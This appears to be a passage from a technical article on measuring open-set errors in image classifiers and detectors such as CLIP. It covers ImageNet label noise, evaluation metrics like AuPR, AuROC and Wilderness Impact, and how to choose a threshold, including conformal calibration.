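An experimenter can avoid this problem by varying distance inside the two-pass test while keeping the same picture. The zebra photograph from the softmax table had similarities of 0.27 to "horse", 0.24 to "cow" and 0.18 to "car". Removing only "zebra" from the list makes the photograph a near unknown, with a highest similarity of 0.27. Removing "horse" as well lowers the highest similarity to 0.24, and removing all animals lowers it to 0.18. The softmax value can rise even as the highest similarity falls, because it depends on the gap to the next-closest name.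 With "horse" gone, "cow" gets 99.8%, more than the 95% that "horse" had. Replacing each deleted animal with an unrelated name keeps the length of the list constant and reduces this effect.

### When the "error" is a correct label

The second pass removes $Y$, the classes that the dataset records for an image. It should remove $V$, the set of all listed names that correctly describe something in the image. If $V$ contains a name that $Y$ lacks, the model can answer correctly with that name and the test will count the answer as an open-set error. Miller and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their method assumes accurate labels and is unsuitable for weakly labelled datasets.

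Right answers tend to have high scores, so these false errors distort precision most at strict thresholds. In the previous section's invented histogram, a threshold of 0.8 let through 45 true positives and 15 open-set errors, for a precision of 75%. If ten of those 15 "errors" were correct names, removing them would raise precision to 45 out of 50, or 90%.

An ImageNet picture can have several valid labels but be given only one. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traces this fault to the way ImageNet's makers collected labels. Annotators saw a picture with one proposed class and only had to confirm that the class was present. They were told to ignore other objects. Kisel and colleagues show a picture labelled "computer mouse" that also contains objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a monitor and a printer. If "computer mouse" is removed from the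 list, "computer keyboard" is a correct answer for this picture, but the test counts it as an error.

Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the 50,000 validation images, or 7,500 to 10,500, show objects from several classes. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites roughly 20% of 20,000 reviewed images. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports about 40% after relabelling 625 classes, which leave out most of the wildlife. There will be fewer false errors than images with several classes, because the model often picks a name that is wrong for every object in the picture. Still, Miller and colleagues used one label per ImageNet image, so some of the very confident open-set errors they found in classifiers are probably correct names for a second object.

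The remedy is to use a multi-label version of the dataset and remove every valid class in the second pass. For ImageNet, one option is ReaL, a set of reassessed labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a newer one, ReImageNet, which has multiple labels, boxes around the visible objects and revised class definitions.

A wrong label affects the test differently depending on whether the picture's true class is on the list. Kisel and colleagues found many tigers in the class "tiger cat", which should contain striped domestic cats. For these pictures, the second pass removes "tiger cat" but leaves "tiger", so it counts the correct answer "tiger" as an error. If no listed class fits the picture, the second pass is sound because the object really is unlisted, but the first pass can count a wrong label as a true positive if the model repeats the annotator's mistake.

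Estimates of the error rate vary with the classes and the method:

| Images examined | Finding | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images, with crowd workers reviewing suspected errors | 5.83% have a wrong label | *When does dough become a bagel?* |
| 625 relabelled ImageNet classes | About 5% have no correct ImageNet class | *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* |
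| 13,450 images in 269 classes, mostly wild animals | 12% have a wrong label; over 90% in some classes | The 2024 paper named below |

The wildlife figures come from a study with ecologists that *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) summarises. They are a reason for caution when building an animal test from ImageNet.

Wrong labels are also more common among images that models misclassify. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 5,646 validation images that also appear in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images on which models fail. The ReaL raters had accepted none of the proposed classes for 39% of these images, compared with 6% of the whole validation set. A good place to look for wrong labels is therefore among images that get the same high-scoring label in both passes, because the model's label already differed from the dataset's in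 pass one.

A person should do this review, because a quick screen can miss most of the wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* established the true labels for one sample, and its screening method, which required two judges to agree, found only 40% of the wrong ones. Relabelling is also fallible. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier corrections of ImageNet and found that more than one study had reviewed 57.2% of the validation images, but only 33% of the whole set had received identical labels from every study that reviewed them.

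If the second pass removes only one of two synonyms from the list, the other is still a correct answer. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and for "sunglasses" and "sunglass". Kisel and colleagues ran a version of CLIP on the training images labelled "laptop" and got "notebook" for 44.6% of them and "laptop" for 35.8%. Words with two meanings cause the opposite problem. ImageNet has two classes named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. Removing the bird class leaves "crane" on the list with the same text embedding, so it can still match images of the bird.

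To find synonyms, the experimenter can list the pairs of names that the model confuses most often in pass one, look up their definitions, and treat true synonyms as one class that enters or leaves the list as a group. A longer name, such as "construction crane", helps with ambiguous words. These decisions need written rules because people may judge meaning differently. Thakur and Singhal had two people judge whether 313 prompts meant the same as the class name. The two agreed on 70.6%, which is what chance would produce given how often each rater used each category.

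If the list contains "dog" but not "husky", a husky labelled "dog" is neither an error nor an unknown object, because it belongs to a class on the list. ImageNet has a few such pairs, although its makers claim it has none: Indian and African elephants are also "tuskers", and a "bathtub" is also a "tub". Parts cause a similar problem. Removing "sports car" from the list leaves "car wheel", and most pictures of sports cars show wheels.

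When removing a class from the list, the experimenter should also remove any names that cover it or name a visible part of it. WordNet, the dictionary of nested categories behind ImageNet's classes, is a useful first filter, but its definitions are too loose to settle every case. Thakur and Singhal score broad prompts separately, because a detector asked for a "vehicle" may correctly box a bus, which should not count as an error even if the test is about bicycles.

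Annotators also miss objects. If a cow stands unlabelled behind a horse, the second pass removes "horse" from the list but not "cow", and a correct detection of the cow counts as an open-set error. The separate-dataset design has the same weakness. Montoya and colleagues examined one such benchmark and found people or parts of people in 106 of its supposedly unknown images and dining tables in 142, although both are VOC classes. Some of these had no label at all, and in many of the dining-table pictures the labels covered only the cutlery, glasses and food. The paper gives counts rather than rates, so it does not show how common the fault is in COCO or Open Images as a whole.

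Montoya and colleagues removed images with overlapping labels automatically, then inspected the rest by hand. Where annotators checked each image for only some of the classes, a missing label does not mean that the object is absent, so the second-pass list should contain only the names of objects that annotators looked for in that image and did not find.

Inspecting every image in a large test is impractical, but the experimenter can estimate the combined effect of these faults from a sample. They draw 200 open-set errors at random from those above the intended threshold and check whether each name fits anything inside its box or, for a classifier, anywhere in the picture. If 20 of the names are correct, about 10% of the errors above that threshold were wrongly counted as errors, with a margin of roughly four percentage points either way.

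## Scoring the test and choosing a threshold

The two-pass test produces two lists of scores, one for true positives and one for open-set errors. For a threshold $\theta$, let $T$ be the number of true positives that score at least $\theta$ and $E$ the number of open-set errors that do. Let $N_T$ and $N_E$ be the totals before any threshold applies. Then

$$\text{open-set precision} = \frac{T}{T + E}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{T}{N_T}$$

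This recall is narrower than the usual one because its denominator contains only the predictions that were right in the first pass. Images the model mislabelled and objects it missed don't lower it. A classifier that gets ten images right out of 50,000 has a recall of 100% if the threshold keeps all ten, so recall has to be read together with ordinary accuracy.

Two common measures fix either precision or recall and report the other. P@95R is the precision at the highest threshold that lets 95% of the true positives pass. R@95P is the recall at the lowest threshold where precision is 95%. R@95P has no value if no threshold brings precision to 95%, as happened with the raw cosine in one of the tests by Miller and colleagues.

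Papers on open-set recognition use several other measures too, and they answer different questions.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| P@95R | If I can afford to lose 5% of the correct labels, how many open-set errors come with the rest? |
| R@95P | If 5% of accepted labels may be open-set errors, how many correct labels can I keep? |
| AuPR | How high is precision on average, over all levels of recall? |
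| AuROC | How often does a random true positive score higher than a random open-set error? |
| Wilderness Impact | How much does precision fall when unlisted objects are added to the test? |
| Absolute Open-Set Error | How many unlisted objects got a listed name? |
| Open-set classification rate | If I tolerate a given rate of false labels on unknown images, what share of known images gets the right label? |

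### CLIP's scores as counts

With softmax as the confidence score, CLIP had 31,023 true positives on ImageNet and 50,000 open-set errors. Its P@95R was 46.2% and its R@95P was 3.4%. To turn the first figure into counts, take 95% of 31,023, which is about 29,470. If these make up 46.2% of the accepted labels, the number of accepted errors is

$$E = T \cdot \frac{1 - P}{P} = 29{,}470 \times \frac{0.538}{0.462} \approx 34{,}300$$

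The same steps work for the second figure.

| Threshold | True positives accepted | Open-set errors accepted | Open-set precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31,023 | 50,000 | 38.3% |
| Set for 95% recall | about 29,470 | about 34,300 | 46.2% |
| Set for 95% precision | about 1,055 | about 56 | 95% |

With no threshold (first row), the classifier already has a precision of 38.3% in this test, so a P@95R of 46.2% (second row) is an improvement of only eight points. That threshold removes 31% of the errors and 5% of the correct labels. The strict threshold removes nearly all the errors, but also 97% of the correct labels.

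Only about 56 errors out of 50,000 score above the strict threshold, so R@95P is more sensitive to faulty labels than P@95R, which depends on tens of thousands of errors.

### Precision depends on how common unknown objects are

Half of the cases in the two-pass test are unknown, a mix that is rare in deployment. To convert a published figure to a different mix, let $u$ be the share of pictures whose object is not on the list, $a$ the classifier's accuracy on listed objects, $r$ the recall at the chosen threshold, and $f$ the share of open-set errors that pass that threshold.

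Out of $M$ pictures, $(1-u)M$ show a listed object. The classifier labels a share $a$ of these correctly, and the threshold keeps a share $r$ of the correct labels. The other $uM$ pictures show an unlisted object. Each gets a listed name, and a share $f$ of these names pass. Dividing out $M$ gives

$$P(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,a\,r}{(1-u)\,a\,r + u f}$$

It is often easier to work with odds, the ratio of correct labels to open-set errors:

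$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1-u}{u} \cdot \frac{a\,r}{f}$$

At $u = 0.5$ the first factor is 1, so the second factor equals the odds computed from the published precision. For CLIP at 95% recall, the precision is 0.462, so the odds are 0.462/0.538 = 0.859. If only 10% of pictures show unlisted objects, the odds for the same classifier rise ninefold to 7.73, a precision of 88.5%.

Open-set precision also leaves out closed-set errors, which Miller and colleagues report separately. CLIP made 18,977 of them, and its precision at 95% recall was 68.5% when only these errors were counted as false positives. Both calculations use the same true positives and scores, so they share a threshold. About 13,550 closed-set errors, or 27% of the known images, must score above it. Adding $0.27(1-u)$ to the denominator of the formula gives the share of all accepted labels that are right.

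| Share of pictures with an unlisted object | Open-set precision, threshold for 95% recall | Same threshold, closed-set errors included | Open-set precision, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 8% | 68% |
| 50% | 46% | 38% | 95% |
| 10% | 88.5% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 99% | 68% | over 99.9% |

When unlisted objects are rare, they cause few errors even for a classifier that is bad at rejecting them. But about a third of the accepted labels in the last row are false, so it would be a serious mistake to read the 99% there as the reliability of the labels. A threshold that gave 95% precision in the test gives 68% for a camera that mostly records unlisted animals.

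The conversion assumes that $a$, $r$ and $f$ carry over from the test to the site, but they may not, because the site's list and unlisted objects differ from those in the test. For detectors, the experimenter should also replace $a$ with the number of true positives per picture with listed objects, and $f$ with the number of accepted errors per picture without listed objects, because one picture can produce dozens of false boxes or none.

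### Areas under curves, and the dispute over AuROC

The measures so far apply to one threshold at a time. AuPR summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, which equals the average precision over all levels of recall. If the scores carried no information, precision would be about $N_T/(N_T + N_E)$ at every threshold, so AuPR would be about 38.3% for CLIP's test. CLIP's actual AuPR was 71.5%.

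AuROC is the area under a different curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate $E/N_E$, the share of open-set errors that pass the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true positive scores higher than a randomly chosen open-set error, with ties counting half. Uninformative scores give 50%, regardless of how many true positives and open-set errors there are. CLIP's AuROC was 79.7%.

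Miller and colleagues report both areas but prefer AuPR because AuROC does not reflect how many errors a model makes. Their comparison of two detectors, ViLD and OVR-CNN, shows how much this can matter. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published P@95R values of 7.5% and 13.0%.

| | ViLD | OVR-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| AuROC | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| AuPR | 60.1% | 75.4% |
| True positives | 16,011 | 13,544 |
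| Open-set errors | 1,485,600 | 190,146 |
| Share of its errors accepted at 95% recall | 13% | 45% |
| Errors accepted per image at 95% recall | 38 | 17 |

ViLD has a better AuROC than OVR-CNN, and at 95% recall it accepts a much smaller share of its errors. Users still get more than twice as many false boxes per picture from ViLD, alongside about three correct ones, because it made almost eight times as many errors before the threshold was applied.

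A detector can raise its AuROC by returning more false boxes. In the invented histogram, 100 true positives and 100 open-set errors give an AuROC of about 74%. If the detector returns another 900 false boxes, all scoring lower than any existing box, AuROC rises to about 97% because every true positive scores higher than every new error. The useful output has not improved, since a threshold of 0.2 still keeps 95 true positives and 75 errors. AuPR is also unchanged.

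AuROC doesn't change when an experimenter collects more unknown images, because recall and the false positive rate are each shares of their own group, whereas AuPR does change. Miller and colleagues object to this property of AuROC, but the case for AuROC starts from it too. Luo and colleagues report a test with 3,669 photographs of pets as the known images. The AuPR for the known class was 0.420 against the 30,752 images of their full benchmark and 0.565 against a subset of 14,285. AuROC was 0.830 and 0.831, so the higher AuPR came mainly from having fewer unknowns, not from better separation.

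McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and reject the common belief that AuPR is generally better when one group is much larger than the other. They write both areas as averages over the scores of the positive cases, here the true positives. Let $t$ be such a score, $\text{FPR}(t)$ the false positive rate with the threshold at $t$, $\pi$ the share of negative cases in the test, and $A(t)$ the share of all cases that score above $t$. Then

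$$\text{AuROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AuPR} = 1 - \pi\, \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{A(t)}\right]$$

The two formulas differ only in the constant $\pi$ and the division by $A(t)$. Few cases pass a high threshold, so $A(t)$ is small there, and dividing by it gives each false positive more weight. AuPR therefore puts the most weight on errors near the top of the ranking, while AuROC weights all errors equally.

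For example, five predictions might be ranked, from highest to lowest score, as error, true, true, error, true. AuROC is then 33%, and AuPR, calculated as the mean precision at the three true positives, is 59%. Swapping the first two predictions, which puts a true positive at the top, raises AuROC to 50% and AuPR to 76%. Swapping the last two instead, which puts an error at the bottom, also raises AuROC to 50% but raises AuPR only to 64%.

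McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on which mistakes do the most harm, not on class imbalance. If false positives are worse, a measure that emphasises the top of the ranking is appropriate. If missed positives are worse, low-scoring positives should get more weight. When nobody has a particular use in mind, there is no reason to prefer correcting one mistake over another, which favours AuROC.

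They also show that AuPR can favour groups in which positives are common. They simulated two groups, with positives making up 5% of one and 1% of the other, and repeatedly corrected whichever mistake would raise AuPR the most. This mainly helped the first group. When they instead shuffled scores at random and kept the best shuffle, the second group's AuROC fell. Tuning a wildlife system for AuPR across several cameras could likewise improve the system where listed animals are common and worsen it where they are rare.

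These are good arguments for models scored on the same positives and negatives, but in an open-set test each detector produces its own. ViLD's 1.5 million errors result from its behaviour, not from sampling, and AuROC ignores how many there are, so it is a poor way to compare detectors. This objection to AuROC is weaker for classifiers, because without a way to reject images they all make the same number of errors, 50,000. Their numbers of true positives still differ, so AuPR partly rewards accuracy. ALIGN and SigLIP both had an AuROC of 81.0%, but the more accurate SigLIP had the higher AuPR, 76.2% against 74.7%.

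Other papers support parts of each position. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, gives an example with rare positives in which AuROC is 0.95, suggesting near-perfect separation, but average precision, a common way of computing AuPR, is 0.32. *Resolving power* (2023) points out that when models are tested on the same cases, AuROC and AuPR can rank them differently only if the models' curves cross. It adds that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when the sample is small and positives are rare. AuPR from such a test can therefore be unreliable.

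The choice of measure can decide which method wins. Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, trained a small classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder for six classes of CIFAR-10 and used the other four classes as unknowns. (This is a classifier with fixed classes, so its results don't describe CLIP with a list of names.) They compared four scores for rejecting images:

| Score | AuROC | AuPR | FPR@95 (lower is better) |
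|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 84.5% | 71.6% | 40.2% |
| Energy, computed from all the class outputs together | 87.5% | 76.1% | **37.6%** |
| Distance to the nearest class average | 87.7% | **80.7%** | 51.8% |
| Distance to the five nearest training images | **88.0%** | 79.7% | 38.1% |

A different method scores best on each measure. The distance to the nearest class average has the best AuPR, but it is the worst of the four methods at the operating point in the last column.

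Bhatti and colleagues treat unknown images as the positive class, while Miller and colleagues treat known images as positive. AuROC is the same either way, but AuPR is not. In Luo and colleagues' test with the pet photographs, AuPR was 0.420 with known images as positives and 0.974 with unknown ones. The choice also changes what FPR@95 measures. In *Open Horizons*, it is the share of known images that the system rejects when it rejects 95% of unknown ones. With known images as positives, it would be the share of unknown images that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones. A reader has to check which class each paper counts as positive before comparing their results.

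### Measures for detectors and a curve for classifiers

Papers on open-set detectors often report two older measures. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) defined the first, Absolute Open-Set Error (AOSE), as the number of detections that pass the rejection test, fall on unknown objects and are not labeled "unknown". AOSE is easy to understand, but it rises with the number of unlisted objects in the dataset and falls as the threshold goes up. Two AOSE values are comparable only if the images and the way of setting the threshold are the same. Even then, a detector can get a low AOSE by detecting very little.

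Wilderness Impact (WI) measures the damage to precision. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) and Su and colleagues both report it at a recall of 80%. With $P_K$ for precision when only known objects count and $P_{K \cup U}$ for precision when unknown objects count too, Su and colleagues' formula is

$$\text{WI} = \left( \frac{P_K}{P_{K \cup U}} - 1 \right) \times 100$$

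Suppose a detector returns 80 correct boxes and 20 wrong ones on known objects, plus 5 boxes on unknown objects. Precision falls from 80/100 to 80/105, and WI is 5. If $C$ is the number of wrong boxes on known objects, the formula reduces to $100\,E/(T + C)$, the number of open-set errors for every 100 other detections. Strangely, a detector can therefore lower its WI by making more mistakes on known objects. With 60 wrong boxes instead of 20, the same 5 open-set errors give a WI of 3.6.

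WI and AOSE may therefore rank methods differently. Among the 13 methods that Su and colleagues compared on OOV-COCO, RegionCLIP had by far the highest AOSE, 8,252, but the fifth-lowest WI. A method that rejects boxes by their energy had the second-lowest AOSE, 4,278, but only the tenth-lowest WI. It is better to report both than just one, provided the report also includes ordinary accuracy on known objects alongside them.

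For classifiers, the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve avoids several of these problems. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, introduced it to compare methods on inputs from unseen classes. It plots two rates against each other:

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known images with the right label and a score} \geq \theta}{\text{all known images}}$$

$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown images with a listed label and a score} \geq \theta}{\text{all unknown images}}$$

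The correct classification rate (CCR) equals $a \times r$, so unlike recall, its denominator includes the images that the classifier got wrong. CLIP's two operating points are a CCR of 58.9% at an FPR of 68.6%, and a CCR of 2.1% at an FPR of 0.11%. Neither rate depends on how many unknown images there are. A reader who knows $u$ for their own site can put the two rates from any point on the curve into the base-rate formula to get the open-set precision there.

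Another measure is the area under this curve. *GHOST* (2025), which presents a method for open-set classifiers, reports it but cautions that it shares many of AuROC's problems, since no system operates at all thresholds at once. The paper also reports the lowest FPR at which CCR is still 95% of the classifier's ordinary accuracy. P@95R uses the same threshold, and CLIP's value is 68.6%.

Sometimes the area under the curve can't be computed. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) explains that some methods give many images scores that can't be distinguished from 1 at any reasonable precision. No threshold can separate these images, so the curve stops before it reaches the low false positive rates that most applications need.

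### Setting a threshold for a real system

None of these measures is enough to choose a threshold, because the right one depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Rejecting a correct label might mean that a biologist has to look at one more picture, while accepting a false label might corrupt a population count or make a robot treat an obstacle as harmless. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) argues that low false positive rates matter most if people must check every accepted case, but that it may be better to aim for more correct classifications in an automated, low-security system.

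Let $c_R$ be the cost of rejecting a correct label and $c_U$ the cost of accepting a listed name for an unlisted object. The average cost per picture is

$$C(\theta) = (1-u)\,a\,\big(1 - r(\theta)\big)\,c_R + u\,f(\theta)\,c_U$$

A full calculation would include a third term for accepted closed-set errors. Without that term, the published results for CLIP give the following costs, in units of $c_R$, for 1,000 pictures, 10% of which contain unlisted objects.

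| Rule | Correct labels lost | Unlisted objects given a name | Cost if both mistakes cost 1 | Cost if a false label costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Threshold for 95% recall | 28 | 69 | 97 | about 1,400 |
| Strict threshold | 539 | 0.1 | about 540 | 542 |
| Reject everything | 558 | 0 | 558 | 558 |

If false labels and lost labels are weighted equally, the threshold for 95% recall hardly improves on having no threshold. If a false label is weighted 20 times as heavily as a lost one, the strict threshold is the best of the four options, but its total weighted error is only 3% lower than with the classifier switched off. An intermediate threshold could do better. Finding it requires the full list of scores, so a test should save every score, not only the summary measures.

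The cost formula also implies that, if we ignore closed-set errors, accepting a single label lowers the expected cost when the probability that it is right exceeds $c_U/(c_U + c_R)$, which is 95.2% when the ratio is 20 to 1. Predictions at the threshold should meet this probability. Open-set precision averages over all predictions above the threshold, including labels that score much higher, so a threshold with 95.2% precision accepts some labels that are less than 95.2% likely to be right.

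To estimate $u$, the user can draw a random sample of pictures from the site, including pictures that the current system rejects, and count those whose object is not on the list. If 40 pictures in a sample of 400 qualify, the estimate is 10%, with a margin of about three percentage points. For CLIP at 95% recall, precision could be anywhere from 85% to 92% because of this margin alone. The share may also change with the season or when someone moves the camera. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) shows for classifiers in general that no single operating point is ideal for every share of positive cases, so a threshold needs rechecking when the share changes.

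Once the costs and $u$ are known, the user runs the model on labelled pictures from the site, with the same list and prompts as the final system, and picks the threshold with the lowest cost. The user then tests that threshold on separate pictures, because it is partly fitted to chance features of the first sample and would look too good if tested there.

The sample also has to be large enough for the error rate the user wants to guarantee. CLIP's strict threshold accepts about one open-set error in 900. In a calibration set with 200 unlisted objects, a threshold like that and many others would most likely accept none. If none of $n$ randomly drawn unlisted objects passes, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). For 200 objects, that is 1.5%, more than ten times the strict threshold's rate.

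Finally, the test should use kinds of unlisted object that played no part in setting the threshold. Dhamija and colleagues divide unknown classes into those that developers have samples of and those that appear only in use. In one experiment, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as a background class, and then showed it characters from Devanagari, an Indian script. Most landed in the background region, but many overlapped with the digits, some with high scores. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* similarly reports that two methods trained with examples of unlisted classes fail when the listed and unlisted classes are very similar.

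For the horse camera, the user could set the threshold with deer and dogs as the unlisted animals, then test it with zebras and donkeys. If the false positive rate is much higher in the test, the user should expect other unlisted animals to cause unexpected false positives in the field and choose a stricter threshold, or add "zebra" and "donkey" to the list.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Luo and colleagues set the thresholds in OODConceptBench with a rule from conformal inference, a branch of statistics that turns a sample of past scores into a bound on the error rate for new cases. The rule needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. It has four steps:

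1. Collect $n$ calibration images that should not count as matches. Luo and colleagues used 2,000, with 500 each from CIFAR-100 and from collections of handwritten digits (MNIST), animals and vehicles (STL-10), and pets (Oxford-IIIT Pet).
2. For each image, compute the similarity to every prompt and keep the highest. The benchmark had 553 prompts.
3. Choose the error rate $\alpha$, here 5%, and compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives 2,001 × 0.95 = 1,900.95, so $k$ is 1,901.
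4. Sort the 2,000 scores from lowest to highest and use the 1,901st as the threshold.

Suppose the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, so that all 2,001 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of drawing them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top 100 places, which has a probability of 100/2,001, just under 5%. If the threshold were the 1,900th score, the probability would be 101/2,001, slightly over 5%, which is why the rule uses $n + 1$ and rounds up.

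Because step 2 keeps only the highest similarity, a new background image has at most a 5% chance of passing for at least one of the 553 prompts. The rule also adapts to each model's scale. The thresholds were about 0.30 for OpenAI's versions of CLIP, about 0.10 for the SigLIP models and 0.58 for one weak model. A common threshold of 0.30 would have been meaningless for most of the models.

The bound limits only the false positive rate $f$, not the number of correct labels rejected or the precision. If 90% of images show unlisted objects, $f$ is 5%, and the system correctly labels and accepts 40% of the known images, open-set precision is only 47%. The 5% is an average over possible calibration samples. With 2,000 independently drawn calibration images, the actual rate for a particular threshold will usually lie between 4% and 6%.

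The guarantee depends on exchangeability, so it holds only for new images that resemble the calibration pool, and unknown objects in the field may not. If a user calibrates the horse camera on 2,000 pictures of empty grassland and gets a threshold of 0.25, the zebra with a similarity of 0.27 to "horse" passes, as will most other zebras. The false positive rate for zebras could be close to 100% without contradicting the theorem, because the calibration pool contained only empty grassland.

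Even within the pool, the 5% bound applies to the mixture as a whole, not to each kind of image. At most 99 of the 2,000 calibration scores lie above the threshold. If all 99 came from the 500 pet pictures, the error rate on pets would be almost 20%, while the overall rate stayed below 5%. Pictures of digits are unlikely to resemble many of the benchmark's concepts, so including them probably allows a higher error rate on the other images. Luo and colleagues state the exchangeability condition and use the rule to compare models on a common basis. The rule is well suited to that purpose, but their 5% is not the error rate of a deployed system.

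A user who wants the guarantee to apply at their own site should calibrate on unlisted objects photographed there, and keep a separate count for each kind that matters. The calibration still leaves out kinds that nobody has photographed yet.

The same reasoning gives a more dependable bound for the listed classes, because the user knows what they are and can collect typical pictures of them. If the user sets the threshold at the 100th-lowest score among 2,000 correct predictions from the site, a new correct prediction has at most a 5% chance of scoring below it, which bounds the loss of true positives. The user still has to measure the rate of open-set errors at that threshold with a test, and for new kinds of object that rate remains an estimate.

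## Test results for image classifiers

Miller and colleagues ran the two-pass ImageNet test on six classifiers. CLIP, ALIGN, CoCa and SigLIP learn from pictures and text. ImageBind and LanguageBind also embed other kinds of data in the same space. The confidence score is the highest softmax value, or the highest sigmoid value for SigLIP.

| Classifier | Accuracy | AuPR | P@95R | R@95P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
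| CLIP | 62.1% | 71.5% | 46.2% | 3.4% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 71.7% | 46.0% | 3.4% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 74.7% | 48.1% | 8.3% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 76.2% | 52.1% | 2.2% (or 5.2%) |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 79.1% | 52.8% | 5.0% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 80.7% | 54.7% | 10.5% |

Keeping 95% of the correct labels means accepting roughly one open-set error for each correct label kept. At this recall, the share of open-set errors that pass works out at between 62% (LanguageBind) and 71% (CoCa). LanguageBind loses about 90% of the correct labels at 95% precision, and the other models lose more.

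The table is a poor guide to which training method is best. The CLIP model is a small version (ViT-B/32), the ImageBind model is labelled "huge", and the ALIGN model is a reimplementation trained on a different dataset. Miller and colleagues write that they wanted to show a general weakness, not to identify the best model.

SigLIP has two values because the paper's tables differ. Two tables list an R@95P of 2.2%, while a third lists 5.2% for what appears to be the same set-up. At 95% precision, SigLIP therefore keeps either about 830 or about 1,970 correct labels out of 37,851. Both values make it nearly useless at that precision, but the discrepancy makes its R@95P too unreliable for a comparison with CoCa or ImageBind.

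### Softmax, cosine and entropy

Replacing the softmax score with the raw cosine lowered AuPR on the five classifiers that use a softmax, by between 3 points (LanguageBind) and nearly 13 (ALIGN). Most of the loss was at strict thresholds. At 95% recall, precision fell by two to four points, but at 95% precision the cosine kept less than 1% of the correct labels, and for ALIGN no threshold reached that precision.

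Entropy had a slightly higher AuPR than softmax on all five, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. At 95% recall, it raised LanguageBind's precision from 54.7% to 58.4% and ImageBind's from 52.8% to 56.3%, but lowered precision for CLIP and ALIGN. Entropy is worth trying because it requires no extra computation. LanguageBind with entropy is the best combination in the study, but it keeps only 11.1% of the correct labels at 95% precision.

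### Open-set errors and ordinary mistakes

The same scores appear much better at catching closed-set errors. For LanguageBind, R@95P is 63.3% when closed-set errors are the only false positives and 10.5% when open-set errors are. But there are 50,000 open-set errors and only 10,757 closed-set ones, and precision falls when there are more errors, even if their scores are the same. The gap therefore does not by itself show that the classifier is far more confident about unlisted objects than about its ordinary mistakes.

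In the next table, the first figure in each pair is for open-set errors and the second is for closed-set errors. The middle column is calculated from the published precisions and counts.

| Classifier | AuROC | Share of errors accepted at 95% recall | R@95P |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.7% / 80.7% | 69% / 71% | 3.4% / 30.0% |
| CoCa | 79.0% / 81.8% | 71% / 70% | 3.4% / 33.1% |
| ALIGN | 81.0% / 81.0% | 67% / 73% | 8.3% / 35.7% |
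| SigLIP | 81.0% / 70.2% | 66% / 83% | 2.2% / 5.1% |
| ImageBind | 82.8% / 83.4% | 65% / 68% | 5.0% / 57.1% |
| LanguageBind | 83.9% / 84.2% | 62% / 66% | 10.5% / 63.3% |

At 95% recall, the threshold rejects about the same share of open-set errors as closed-set errors, and a slightly larger share for five of the six classifiers. The large gap in precision at 95% recall (for LanguageBind, 54.7% open-set and 84.1% closed-set) therefore comes entirely from the higher number of open-set errors.

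The strict threshold is different, and the published figures don't settle it directly. One can estimate it with the binormal model, a standard approximation that assumes both groups of scores follow bell curves after some rescaling. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the share of errors accepted and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(r) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(f)$$

P@95R and R@95P each give one point on this line, and the two points determine $a$ and $b$. For LanguageBind, the fitted lines imply AuROCs of 83.1% and 84.3%, close to the published 83.9% and 84.2%. One can then change the number of errors without changing the distribution of their scores.

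| LanguageBind's R@95P | 10,757 errors | 50,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors score like closed-set errors | 63.3% (published) | about 28% |
| Errors score like open-set errors | about 54% | 10.5% (published) |

On this estimate, the larger number of errors explains between two thirds and four fifths of the gap, depending on the order of the changes. For CLIP, it explains roughly half to three fifths. The rest is real overconfidence, as Miller and colleagues suspected.

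Softmax itself produces much of this overconfidence. Every closed-set error comes back as an open-set error in the second pass, and its score rises. With $p_k$ for the winning wrong name's softmax value in the first pass and $p_{\text{true}}$ for the true name's, the new value is

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{1 - p_{\text{true}}}$$

When a classifier gives an image 50% for a wrong name and 45% for the right one, removing the right name from the list raises the wrong one to 91%. When it gives 60% for the right name and 38% for the runner-up, the same change raises the runner-up to 95%. The classifier was uncertain between two names in both cases, but the scores no longer show this once one of them is removed.

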